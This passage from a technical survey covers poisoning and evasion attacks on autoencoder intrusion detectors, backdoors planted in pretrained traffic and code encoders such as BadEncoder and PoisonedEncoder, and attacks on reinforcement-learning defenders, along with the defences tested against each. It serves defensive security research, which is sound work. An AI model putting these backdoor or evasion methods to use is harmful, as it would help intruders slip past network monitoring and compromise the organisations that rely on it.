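An intruder may also be active while the company collects its first training data. There is no earlier detector to reject the attack traffic, so the intruder doesn't have to keep it below a threshold. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, measured the effect by adding 5%, 8% or 12% of ordinary attack traffic to the training data of six kinds of detector. The table shows their average F1 scores over 20 runs, without contamination → with 12%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, and 100 is perfect:

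| Detector | How it works | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CICIDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | Plain autoencoder | 93.8 → 69.9 | 94.1 → 81.1 | 63.0 → 42.0 |
| DUAD | Autoencoder that repeatedly reselects its training data | 96.6 → 88.0 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 43.7 |
| DAGMM | Autoencoder combined with a density estimate | 93.8 → 40.7 | 86.0 → 77.7 | 41.7 → 15.9 |
| DSEBM | Network that assigns high "energy" to unusual data | 96.7 → 92.5 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 |
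| ALAD | Generative adversarial network | 94.7 → 82.6 | 89.4 → 83.7 | 49.5 → 35.0 |
| NeuTraLAD | Network that compares learned variations of each record | 93.7 → 81.7 | 94.4 → 82.1 | 61.7 → 24.8 |

The CICIDS2018 results matter most, because the attacks in the other two datasets are old and easier to tell apart from normal traffic. Five of the six detectors lost between 14 and 37 points on CICIDS2018. DSEBM lost only one point, but even without contamination it was the weakest of the six.

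Poison from a single type of attack can do harm in much smaller amounts. When Nkashama and colleagues added 1% poison from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, the plain autoencoder's F1 score fell from 63 to 53, and it no longer detected any botnet attacks. In the toy model, 1% poison at the edge would move the centre by only 0.01T. The autoencoder can apparently learn the botnet's pattern alongside the normal ones, so a small share of poison can hide an attack that is far from the average of the clean data.

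These tests probably understate the damage, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise the F1 score on labelled test data. An operator without labels might instead use the 99th percentile of errors on supposedly benign data. If 12% of those data were attacks, the threshold might well be the error of an attack, and the detector would then accept most traffic resembling that attack.

### Removing the poison before training

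DUAD uses a form of robust training, which tries to limit the influence of bad data while the model learns. It groups similar records, trains on the groups that vary least, and repeats the selection as training continues. With contaminated data, it lost only 0.2 points on NSL-KDD but 24 points on CICIDS2018, probably because many attacks in CICIDS2018 resemble normal traffic. The repeated grouping also makes DUAD slow to train on large datasets.

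A filter can instead clean the data once, before any detector trains on them. The filter that Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, propose is called Bopeto. It trains an autoencoder for just ten rounds and records how similar each rebuilt copy is to its original after every round. It then calculates how much the changes in similarity vary:

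σ = standard deviation of (s₁ − s₀, s₂ − s₁, …)

where sₜ is the similarity after round t. Suppose a benign record's similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Every change is 0.1, so σ is 0. If an attack's similarity goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.6 and 0.85, the changes are 0.25, −0.15 and 0.25, and σ is 0.19. A standard outlier detector then removes the records with unusual values of σ. The operator doesn't need to know how much of the data is contaminated.

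Masakuna and colleagues tested Bopeto with eight detectors on ten datasets, including network traffic, medical records and images. It removed up to 100% of the contamination while keeping at least 90% of the clean data, and raised the average F1 score by 11.2%. But it also removes some records from uncontaminated data, and it had difficulty separating attacks from normal records in one set of simulated network traffic.

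Bopeto is also less effective when contamination is heavy, because it relies on attacks being rare. This is a serious limitation against the poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues describe, in which poison can outnumber the clean training data. Masakuna and colleagues used existing anomalies as the contamination in their tests of Bopeto. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who would choose poison whose similarity rose as steadily as that of benign data.

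### Making drift harder

Kravchik and colleagues tried three ways to slow the poisoning. The simplest was to lower the threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. As the threshold fell, attack 7 needed more poison and eventually became impossible. On SWaT, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms, so the 0.2 used in many of the successful attacks was higher than necessary. A threshold that low might cause false alarms on a network with more varied traffic.

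Rebuilding longer sequences also helped, as the table of SWaT attacks shows, and F1 on the whole SWaT dataset fell only from 0.846 with single time steps to 0.828 with sequences of 30. The third defence ran two autoencoders side by side, one on sequences of 2 steps and the other on sequences of 22, and raised an alarm if either did. On sine waves, hiding an attack of size 0.5 took 8 poison sequences against the short detector alone, 5 against the long one alone and 62 against both together. The attack still succeeded, but an operator would have had much longer to notice it.

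An operator can also check for drift by measuring the false alarm rate on clean data after each retraining. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier version of the detector and stops the updates. This works because a detector with a fixed radius starts rejecting some clean data as it moves. Kloft and Laskov analysed this rule and proved that, with α at 0.5% and 5% poison, the centre can move by at most 0.058 radii on average, even when the detector rejects clean data that fall outside the shifted boundary.

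The same check is much weaker for an autoencoder. In both Kravchik papers, the attacker chooses poison that leaves clean data free of alarms, and adds extra clean data if false alarms appear. A successful attack would therefore pass the check, at least if the operator's clean data resembled the attacker's. The operator could also replay recorded attacks after each retraining to confirm that the detector still catches them. Neither paper tests this defence, which could reveal poison meant to hide one of those attacks but might miss poison meant to hide a new one.

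Checking data is harder in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared detector without showing each other their data. Suppose, again as a toy model, that 20 companies each send a centre to a server, which averages them. If one dishonest company reports 20T while the others report 0, the shared centre moves by T in a single round. If the server limits each report to a distance of T from the current shared centre, the dishonest company has the same effect as 5% poison, and the centre settles at about 0.053T. This protection depends on the honest companies reporting clean centres. An intruder who poisons the traffic of ten companies moves the shared centre as far as 50% poison would, even if every company reports its centre honestly.

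## Attacks on pretrained encoders of traffic, logs and code

Suppose the imagined company wants one tool to flag intrusions in its network traffic, one to identify the application behind each connection, and one to sort malware into families. It doesn't have the large collection of labelled connections needed to train each tool from scratch, so it downloads an encoder f that another organisation trained on unlabelled traffic. The encoder turns each input x into a vector f(x), and the company trains three small classifiers on these vectors, one for each tool. An attacker who can control f(x) may mislead all three tools without knowing how any of them works.

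### How an encoder learns without labels

Many encoders learn by predicting hidden parts of their input. For bytes, training lowers

L = −(1/M) Σ log P(hidden byte | visible bytes)

where M is the number of hidden bytes and the sum runs over all of them. A network that gives each correct byte a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One that guesses evenly among the 256 possible values has a loss of 5.55. On well-encrypted data no network can do much better than that, because the visible bytes reveal nothing about the hidden ones. The useful bytes in encrypted traffic are those that stay readable, such as packet headers and parts of the handshake, the opening messages in which two computers agree on how to encrypt.

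Contrastive learning instead trains the network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same input and dissimilar vectors to copies of different inputs. For images, the alterations include random cropping and changes of colour. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, describe SimCLR, a popular version that makes two copies of each input in a batch. For copies i and j of the same input, the loss is

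ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/t) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/t) ]

Here zᵢ is the vector of copy i after it has passed through a small extra network used only in training, and t is a constant called the temperature. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A batch of two inputs gives four copies. With t = 0.5, if copy i has a similarity of 0.5 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two copies, the loss is 0.64. Raising the similarity to its partner to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.34.

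The company can freeze the finished encoder and train only the small classifiers, which leaves f exactly as downloaded. Or it can fine-tune, which also changes the encoder's weights. This choice affects whether an attack on the encoder reaches the tools.

### Moving a vector next to a benign one

An intruder who wants a malicious connection x to pass as harmless can pick a benign connection b and look for a change δ that solves

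maximise over δ: sim(f(x + δ), f(b)), where x + δ is real traffic that still carries out the attack

This attack needs no label, because the vector of connection b serves as the target. If the malicious connection's vector became identical to b's, every tool that uses only the vector would treat the two connections alike. If the vectors are only close, the result depends on the tool. Suppose b has the vector (1, 0), the malicious connection has (0, 1), and padding moves the malicious connection to (0.8, 0.6), which raises the similarity from 0 to 0.8. A tool that raises an alarm when the second number exceeds 0.7 no longer raises one, but a tool with a limit of 0.5 still does.

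The attacker needs the encoder's gradients, which are easy to compute when anyone can download the encoder. *BESA* (2025) describes how attackers can copy an encoder that a company offers only as a cloud service, and then attack the copy. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers attackers who download or buy an encoder and seek perturbations that harm any tool built on it, even after fine-tuning. These attackers want any wrong answer, not a chosen one, and must keep their changes invisible to people, a condition that applies to images rather than packets. A limited search found no measurements of the targeted attack on a traffic encoder.

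On a network, the choice of b would matter a great deal, because an intruder can easily pad or delay a packet but often can't shorten it. *NetGuise* (2026) addresses this problem in attacks on classifiers that identify encrypted traffic from its first packets. It adds only padding and delays, keeps the order and number of packets, and respects limits on packet size, bandwidth and latency. It selects an example of the target class that the traffic can approach through these changes. An attacker could choose b in the same way, although NetGuise was not designed specifically for pretrained encoders.

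### Poisoning the unlabelled data

An attacker can also influence the encoder before anyone downloads it. Builders often collect unlabelled data automatically, so an attacker may be able to add to the collection just by publishing something. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, look for a set of poison P that solves

maximise over P: average of sim(f_P(x), f_P(r)), where f_P is the encoder trained on the clean data and P together

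Here x is the input that the attacker wants tools to misclassify, and each r is a reference input from the class the attacker wants them to report. Solving this directly would require the clean data and the training loss, which the attacker doesn't have. PoisonedEncoder instead pastes x and r together into one image. Random cropping often produces one copy that shows mostly x and another that shows mostly r, and the builder's contrastive training then makes their vectors similar.

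Poisoned images made up 1% of the training data, or 500 images in a dataset of 50,000. The attack was tried ten times on each of six combinations of datasets, with a single target image per trial, and succeeded in four to ten of the ten trials. In one combination, the average similarity between target and references rose from 0.18 to 0.69. The tools' accuracy on other images usually changed by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poison.

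The attack depends on contrastive learning with random cropping. A traffic encoder trained to represent two parts of the same connection similarly would have a similar weakness, because an intruder could send connections that begin like an attack and continue like ordinary browsing. An encoder trained only to predict hidden bytes is not trained to match parts of a connection, so the attacker would need another method.

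### A backdoor that every tool inherits

BadEncoder requires more access. The attacker takes a finished encoder, changes its weights and passes it on, for example by publishing it for download. Write f for the clean encoder and f′ for the altered one. Let e be the trigger, r a reference input from the target class, and x any input from the attacker's own unlabelled data. The attacker trains f′ to minimise L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and

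L₀ = −average of sim(f′(x with e), f′(r))
L₁ = −average of sim(f′(r), f(r))
L₂ = −average of sim(f′(x), f(x))

Minimising L₀ gives every input with the trigger nearly the same vector as r. L₁ keeps r's own vector where the clean encoder put it, so that tools still assign r to the right class. L₂ keeps the vectors of ordinary inputs close to their original positions, which preserves accuracy. Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn, in a test whose clean encoder gave an accuracy of 76.14%:

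| Term removed | Accuracy without the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L₀ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L₁ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L₂ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

The attack's success rate was between 95.04% and 99.73% across six combinations of datasets. The trigger was a white square covering about a tenth of the image. The attacker saw none of the data used to train the tools, and collected a single reference image from the internet. With three different pictures of trucks as the reference, the success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%, probably because the tool misclassified two of the pictures. Using all three together gave 99.24%, so an attacker who cannot test the victim's tool can use several references.

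A network intruder could choose one benign connection as r, and any malicious connection with the trigger would then look like that connection to every tool. The trigger could also be easier to produce than in the test of Q-Incept, because an intruder writes the bytes of their own traffic. In that test, the trigger was an extra number that nothing on the simulated network could set. The intruder's trigger would still have to keep the packet valid and survive the company's preprocessing, which may remove addresses and ports.

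To attack a supervised intrusion detector, an attacker must influence the detector's own training data. In *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), the attacker poisons the network traffic used for training, and in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), the attacker also changes labels. BadEncoder can work even when all of the company's own data and labels are correct.

BadEncoder and PoisonedEncoder are both several years old and were tested on images. Most later work also uses images. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tests a defence against BadEncoder and a successor called DRUPE. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor in vision encoders that becomes active through fine-tuning, so a company that inspected the encoder before fine-tuning it might find nothing wrong.

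### Encoders of encrypted traffic

Several research groups have adapted methods from language and image processing to network traffic. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, and *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describe the main encoders:

| Encoder | Main training task on unlabelled traffic |
|---|---|
| ET-BERT | Predict hidden two-byte units; decide whether two packets belong to the same burst |
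| TrafficFormer | Predict hidden units; work out the direction, order and connection of packets |
| YaTC, NetMamba | Rebuild hidden parts of an image made from the first five packets |
| netFound | Predict hidden parts of headers and the start of the contents, with timing as extra input |
| Pcap-Encoder | Rebuild packets; answer questions about header fields |

The closest thing to a direct attack on these encoders is a robustness test in *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025), which introduces the encoder Nepco. The test altered bytes in CIC-EVSE, a dataset from electric-vehicle charging equipment, and compared Nepco with ET-BERT, TrafficFormer and TraGe. All four models were more sensitive to changes in the bytes most important to the classification than to random changes. After training on altered samples, all four kept a macro-F1 score (the average F1 over all classes)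 above 0.84 at every level of alteration tested.

This is useful evidence that the models depend on particular bytes, but weak evidence about real attackers. Changing an arbitrary byte can make a packet invalid or break the attack it carries. The training samples had the same kinds of changes as the test samples, so the defence may fail against an attacker who chooses changes differently. The test also altered the inputs of complete classifiers without trying to move a vector to a chosen position, so it does not show whether one change could mislead several tools.

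### Scores that came from leaks

A robustness test also assumes that the model has learned something about traffic in the first place. Zhao and colleagues examined how ET-BERT identifies which of 120 websites an encrypted packet belongs to. Earlier studies had divided individual packets at random between training and test data, so packets from the same connection ended up in both. Every TCP packet carries a sequence number, which starts at a random value and increases during the connection. A model can therefore match a test packet to training packets with nearby numbers and copy their label. The table shows fine-tuned ET-BERT's accuracy:

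| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets divided at random | 97.4% |
| The same, with random starting weights instead of pretraining | 97.1% |
| Sequence numbers and timestamps randomised in the test data only | 19.5% |
| Sequence numbers and timestamps randomised in training and test data | 52.2% |
| Each connection kept entirely in training or test data | 28.0% |

Pretraining contributed almost nothing to the 97.4% accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues kept connections whole and froze the encoder, accuracy fell to 10.9%. Simple decision-tree models with hand-picked header features did better than the five published encoders, even without IP addresses. Their best macro-F1 score was 41%, compared with 39% for the best fine-tuned encoder. The frozen encoders did much better at separating malware from benign traffic, with accuracies of at least 97.6%. However, Zhao and colleagues consider that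 task very simple, and the malware ran in a controlled environment.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, reply that better training tasks make pretraining worthwhile. They point out that a network can often solve ET-BERT's task by copying. The task splits the bytes a, b, c, d into the overlapping units (a, b), (b, c) and (c, d), so when the middle unit is hidden, b and c still appear in its neighbours. Predicting single bytes instead raised the macro-F1 score on the 120 websites from 60% to 86%, with the first five packets of each connection as input and addresses and ports hidden. Their best model, AlignTraffic, adds contrastive learning and beat simpler models by 6 to 31 percentage points on four public tasks. Pretraining can therefore help, although they report weaknesses on Tor traffic, which conceals the application,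 and on single packets.

Keeping connections whole does not remove every shortcut. When Liu, Mao and colleagues left addresses and ports visible, ET-BERT's score rose from 60% to 85%, because many of them occurred with only one website. A detector that recognises malware by its server's address might pass a test that alters other bytes, then fail when the intruder rents a new server. Relying on sequence numbers is even more fragile, because every new connection starts with a new random number even if the intruder changes nothing.

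Legitimate features can be fragile as well. AlignTraffic's accuracy fell from 90% to 61% when the researchers shuffled the contents of the first packet in each sample, but only to 89% when they shuffled the contents of the other four. The first packet can contain the server's part of the handshake, which an intruder who runs the server could make resemble a popular website's reply. The result shows that an attacker would probably start with this packet, although shuffling bytes is not itself such an attack.

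The leaks also make it hard to apply BadEncoder's results to traffic. Jia and colleagues trained their tools on vectors from a frozen encoder, but published traffic encoders work well on hard tasks only after fine-tuning, which can change an encoder drastically. Before fine-tuning, 71% of packets in ET-BERT's vector space had no packet from the same website among their five nearest neighbours. After fine-tuning in the set-up with leaks, all five neighbours came from the same website for 97% of packets. A backdoor might not survive that change. Testing this would require a backdoored traffic encoder, several tools built on it, and test data without leaks.

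### Logs and program code

Log models learn from sequences of events instead of bytes. DeepLog predicts the next event from the recent ones and raises an alarm if the actual event is not among the likely ones. LogBERT hides some events and predicts them from the rest. An intruder could try to evade either model by choosing commands that produce common events, or poison it by repeating an unusual sequence until the model learns to predict it. Adding events is easier than removing them, because removal requires control over the software that writes the log.

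Code encoders assign similar vectors to functions that do similar things, which lets analysts search for known malicious code in new files. An attacker can change a program's vector without changing what the program does, by inserting instructions that never run or replacing instructions with equivalent ones. Code gives the attacker more freedom than a packet header does, because the header's fields have fixed positions and meanings. The results for traffic encoders are therefore poor evidence of how well attacks on log or code encoders would work.

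### Defences and where researchers tested them

Liu, Jia and Gong tested five defences against PoisonedEncoder, all on images. Removing clusters of similar images before training stopped the basic attack, but missed nearly all the poison when the attacker cropped the images before pasting them together. Training 100 encoders on small random samples and taking a majority vote among the resulting classifiers reduced the attack's success to zero, but also cut accuracy from about 71% to 43%. Training without random cropping reduced accuracy by a similar amount, and stopping training early also reduced it. Fine-tuning on clean images weakened the attack without reducing accuracy, but it requires a large clean dataset, which is difficult to collect on a network that may already contain an intruder.

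Users can inspect an encoder for signs of a backdoor before using it. BadEncoder leaves one such sign, because its trigger makes the encoder produce almost the same vector for very different inputs. An inspector can search for a small pattern that has this effect. Jia and colleagues instead tried two existing detectors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, and neither could identify the backdoored classifiers. MNTD also had low accuracy when they adapted it to encoders. Poison-then-Hide cites newer methods for image encoders, including DeDe, which uses a decoder to detect inputs that contain a trigger, and CLIP-Inspector, which tries to reconstruct the trigger.

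Secure Transfer Learning is meant to train a clean tool from a suspect encoder without needing to find the backdoor. In one test, on photographs of house numbers, it reduced the success rate of BadEncoder's backdoor from about 98% to under 5%. If it also works on traffic, the method would suit a company that has to download its encoder.

Adversarial pretraining trains the encoder itself on adversarial inputs to try to prevent evasion. Only the encoder's builder can do this, and for traffic the altered inputs would have to correspond to real packets. Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders proposes a defence for users who control only the fine-tuning.

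Of the encoder defences covered here, only training on altered samples has been tested on security data, in the Nepco experiment. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* uses intrusion data, but its defence protects a supervised classifier. The shortage extends beyond encoders. Mohus and Li (2023) reviewed 86 papers in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* and found a noticeable lack of defences other than differential privacy, which limits how much a model reveals about any one training record.

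Leaks are easier to address. An evaluator can avoid splitting connections between training and test data, hide addresses and ports, and report results with a frozen encoder. *ShortcutCatcher*, by Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, automates part of this work by comparing a model's behaviour on its training data with its behaviour on a separate dataset, which exposes features that are useful only on the training data. The comparison is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a trigger that appears in neither dataset would not change the model's behaviour on either.

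## How these attacks differ from attacks on classifiers

Surveys of attacks on deep reinforcement learning often argue that policies have security problems that classifiers lack. In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) say the main reason is that a policy makes a sequence of decisions, while most other models make single predictions. Researchers who study training without labels argue instead that the lack of labels leaves defenders without their means of finding poisoned data.

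Whether these are differences of kind or of degree affects how much new work a defence needs. A difference is one of kind if it removes something that defences for classifiers rely on. If that thing still exists but costs more to obtain, the difference is one of degree. The table compares the main cases:

| Model | What the attacker changes | What counts as success | When the harm appears | What the defender can check |
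|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Inputs, training records, labels or weights | A wrong class | With the wrong verdict | Verdicts and training labels, against known answers |
| Policy | Observations, rewards, stored experience, weights, or only the intruder's own moves | A lower return, or a state the attacker has chosen | Often several steps later | Readings against other sensors; returns in a simulator |
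| Autoencoder | Traffic that it scores or later learns from | An attack with an error below the threshold | When the attack passes; for poison, after retraining | False alarms on clean data; alarms on recorded attacks |
| Pretrained encoder | Inputs, unlabelled training data or weights | A malicious input with a vector close to a benign one | When a tool uses the vector | Each tool's accuracy; very different inputs with nearly the same vector |

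### What carries over from classifiers

An autoencoder with a threshold sorts traffic into two classes, so an attacker can treat it as a classifier. The attacker only has to convert the reconstruction error e into a probability:

P(attack | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ − e(x)))

This probability exceeds one half exactly when the autoencoder raises an alarm. The correct label for a malicious connection is "attack", and the usual classification loss is −log P(attack | x). The loss rises as e falls, so the fast gradient sign method gives

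x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss) = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ e)

In the detector with two features and a threshold of 4, the stolen records produced an error of 8 and a classification loss of 0.02. Padding the connection lowered the error to 2 and raised the loss to 2.13, so the same step attacks both the classifier and the autoencoder here. The plus sign in the printed formula for PANDA would be correct if L were this classification loss instead of the reconstruction error.

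Policies also have a lot in common with classifiers. Behzadan and Munir argue that a deep Q-network and a deep classifier have essentially the same structure and function, so gradient attacks on one should work on the other. Some reinforcement-learning detectors are effectively classifiers, including the one that Zhang and colleagues attacked, whose verdicts have no effect on the next record. McFadden and colleagues warn that treating classification as a sequence of decisions creates false dependencies between independent samples. They found this or another error in how the task was modelled in 23 of the 66 papers they reviewed, and for detection tasks they recommend contextual bandits, which treat each decision separately.

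Poisoning and backdoor attacks on classifiers were also already known. In an example from Behzadan and Munir, a spam filter retrains on new mail, and an attacker corrupts it by marking spam as legitimate. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) lists poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples as known problems of supervised classifiers. The type of attack therefore can't be what makes attacks on deep reinforcement learning and unsupervised models new.

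### One error can cost many steps

Suppose a server earns the company one point per step for ten steps, and at step 3 an intruder reaches a laptop next to it. If the defender agent isolates the laptop, the server earns all ten points. If a false reading makes the agent wait, the intruder takes over the server, which earns nothing from step 4 to step 10, so the company loses 7 points from one missed isolation. A classifier that earns one point for each of ten correct labels loses only 1 point if it gets the third label wrong.

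Both models made one wrong decision in ten, but the agent lost more points. An attacker would have to alter seven inputs to take 7 points from the classifier, but only one, at the right moment, to take as many from the agent. A second false reading at step 6 would take no more points, because the server is already lost. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an attack's effects may take several steps to appear, which makes the attack harder to design and its success harder to measure.

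This also complicates adversarial training. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing from it, while one that is too weak adds little robustness. If the training attack always made the agent lose the server at step 3, every choice from step 4 onwards would earn zero, and the agent could not learn which choices were better.

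The effect is clearest in guarantees. If a proof covers nine of a classifier's ten inputs, and its labels on those nine are correct, the classifier is certain to get at least nine points. If a proof covers the agent's actions at every step except step 3, an attack at that step can lead to states the proof doesn't cover, so only the 3 points from the first three steps are certain. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) make this objection to step-by-step certificates in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* and instead certify the total reward.

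Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier defence's method of adding Gaussian noise to inputs, but they needed a new proof. The classifier proof compares one noisy input with a copy that the attacker has shifted by a fixed amount. Over several steps, the attacker can observe what the agent did at step 1 before choosing the change for step 2. Because the agent's action depended partly on the noise, the change at step 2 does too, and the shifted observations no longer follow a Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds. In the worst case, an attacker who adapts can do no more damage than one who uses the whole budget on the first step. The resulting formula has the same form as the one for a single classifier input.

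The example assumes that the damage is permanent. If the agent restored the server in time for step 6, it would lose 2 points instead of 7. The example also compares an agent in charge of a server with a classifier that only labels connections. If the company used a fixed rule to isolate any laptop that the classifier flagged, one missed connection could also lead to a loss of 7 points. Errors build up because each decision changes the situation in which the system makes the next one. Reinforcement learning is designed for such tasks, but classifiers are sometimes used in them too.

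### Winning with real moves

An intruder can lower a policy's return without falsifying anything. Masukawa and colleagues trained attackers that did this on two simulators. A defence that looks for forged readings would find none. Attacks on classifiers can also avoid forgery, so this alone does not distinguish the two kinds of attack. The intruder who padded the theft with 2 MB of junk really sent it, and the company's sensors counted it correctly.

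A clearer difference is in what a perfect model can achieve. A classifier that labels every input correctly gets a perfect score whatever the attacker sends, but a policy that always takes the best action can still lose points. Suppose an intruder keeps reinfecting the file server through a flaw the agent can't repair. Restoring the server loses 1 point each time and waiting loses 3.42, so the agent is right to restore it. After 60 infections the company has lost 60 points, even though every alert was true and the agent responded correctly each time.

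To measure an attack on a policy, researchers must therefore compare the policy's result with the best that any policy could have achieved against the same intruder. Only the shortfall from that best result shows a weakness in the learned policy. The comparison is simpler for a classifier because the correct labels already define the best score. This is a difference in kind, but it affects how researchers measure an attack more than how an intruder carries it out.

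The attacker of a policy also has more possible goals. *Baiting AI* (2026), a paper on industrial control systems, contrasts attacks that aim to reduce a classifier's accuracy with attacks that aim to lower an agent's total reward or steer the system into a dangerous state. It also points out that every step of an episode gives the attacker another opportunity. Attackers of classifiers have many opportunities too, since a busy detector judges thousands of connections an hour, but one verdict usually does not affect how easy the next is to manipulate.

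The agent's sensors miss some of what an intruder does. McFadden and colleagues give the example of stolen credentials, a hidden state that still matters after the theft. In 40 of the 66 papers they reviewed, the researchers at least partly failed to deal with incomplete observations, and in 20 of those the failure was clear. A classifier that judges connections one at a time has the same weakness.

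Random actions can make an attack harder to recognise. Behzadan and Munir, as well as Ilahi and colleagues, argue that an observer may be unable to tell an action the attacker forced from one the agent would have taken anyway. If an agent isolates a suspicious laptop 80% of the time, one decision to wait is weak evidence of tampering. Five such decisions in a row would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), but by then the intruder may have finished. An operator could remove much of this uncertainty by recording the random numbers behind each action and replaying the decision on a clean copy of the policy. The replay would reveal altered weights but not a false observation, because the clean copy would respond to the false observation in the same way.

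### Training data without correct answers

Each record used to train a supervised classifier has a label, which an analyst can check for errors. Defences can also use labels automatically. "Reject on negative impact", for example, discards training examples that make a classifier perform worse. Mohus and Li list it among the defences that appear to work only for classification. They also report that two defences against poisoning, pruning a network's neurons and grouping its internal activations, do not work for generative models such as generative adversarial networks. But adversarial training and some other defences appear in both the supervised and the unsupervised literature, so the lack of labels does not rule out every defence.

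Attacks on an autoencoder differ less from attacks on a classifier than it seems. The operator trains the autoencoder on traffic that is supposed to be benign, which amounts to giving every record the same label. An intruder who slips attack traffic into the training data has in effect mislabelled it, much as the attacker did with the spam filter. An analyst could investigate a sample of the records and label the attacks correctly, but nobody has paid for that work. Kloft and Laskov's limit on drift for a simple detector also shows that some protection is possible without labels.

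Poison is harder to find in an encoder's training data. The encoder's builder does not claim that the records are benign, and malicious traffic may be useful for training. There is also no correct vector for a connection, since a good vector is one that helps later tools, which may not exist yet. An analyst could identify every malicious record and still miss poison made entirely from harmless ones.

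In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters on three image datasets. They planted backdoors by poisoning 1% of the training data, with and without labels. For two of the three types of trigger, the poisoned images in the supervised test came from the target class and kept their correct labels, so checking the labels would have found no errors.

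In supervised training, the poison left two signs that a defender can search for. The network's loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, because a network learns to connect a simple trigger with a label faster than it learns what the objects in the images look like. In the main comparison, poisoned and clean images also formed separate clusters in the network's internal vectors.

Neither sign was reliable in contrastive training. Both the trigger and the object help the network match the two copies of an image, so it learned them together. The loss on poisoned images fell at about the same pace as the loss on clean ones, and the vectors of poisoned images overlapped with those of clean images from the target class. The backdoors still worked, with success rates of 62% to 98% on one dataset and 42% to 48% on the hardest dataset. Li and colleagues concluded that defences built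 for supervised training are often inadequate for contrastive training. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) cites two other groups who reached the same conclusion.

These results suggest that attacks on contrastive encoders differ in kind from attacks on classifiers, because the traces that the defences search for largely disappear. The results are less informative about network security, because all the data were images. Many traffic encoders learn by predicting hidden bytes, and poison might leave different traces in them.

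Policies have no labels either, and Behzadan and Munir add that a policy's training data never settle into a fixed pattern. A common defence for classifiers is to look for a shift in the training data, since poison causes one, but an agent that explores also causes such shifts. The defence has the same problem with a classifier or an autoencoder that retrains on a changing network, so policies differ from other systems that keep learning only in degree.

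### One encoder, many tools

If the imagined company's three tools share an encoder, one attack may defeat all of them, so having three tools may add little protection. Suppose an attack succeeds against each tool 30% of the time. All three would fail together only 2.7% of the time (0.3³) if they failed independently, but up to 30% of the time if the same misplaced vector caused every failure.

Separate models are not fully independent, because adversarial inputs often transfer between them, so the real gap is probably smaller than the one between 2.7% and 30%. Labelled training can also create this dependence. Jia and colleagues discuss an older attack that plants a backdoor in a "teacher" classifier trained on labelled data, so that models built from it inherit the backdoor. The backdoor spreads because developers reuse the network, regardless of how it was first trained.

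Unlabelled training makes such reuse more attractive, since one large collection of traffic can serve tasks nobody planned for when collecting it. It can also make the encoder harder to inspect. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (2021) notes that the training data and the encoder may both be proprietary, in which case the company can examine neither. But a good shared encoder can benefit every tool that uses it. Liu, Qu and colleagues studied whether pretrained encoders could reduce the accuracy loss and inefficiency of secure training methods, and their paper's title reports an improvement. Sharing an encoder means that a fault or a repair affects more tools, so the difference from attacks on classifiers is one of degree.

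### Kind and degree

The strongest difference in kind is that a policy's decisions affect its later inputs. Behzadan and Munir note that supervised learning can be written as a special case of reinforcement learning, but not the reverse. A classifier corresponds to a policy whose actions never change the next state. Proofs and tests that treat each decision separately rely on that condition and can fail without it. Encoders also differ in kind from classifiers because an input has no correct output vector, although the evidence comes from images. Evading an autoencoder and spreading a fault through a shared encoder are closer to familiar attacks on classifiers.

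A system's training method doesn't reliably indicate which defences it needs. A reinforcement-learning detector that only labels independent records can use defences made for classifiers. An ordinary classifier that automatically disconnects machines from the network needs those defences too, along with tests that measure the effects of each mistake over many steps.

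## The defences still to be built

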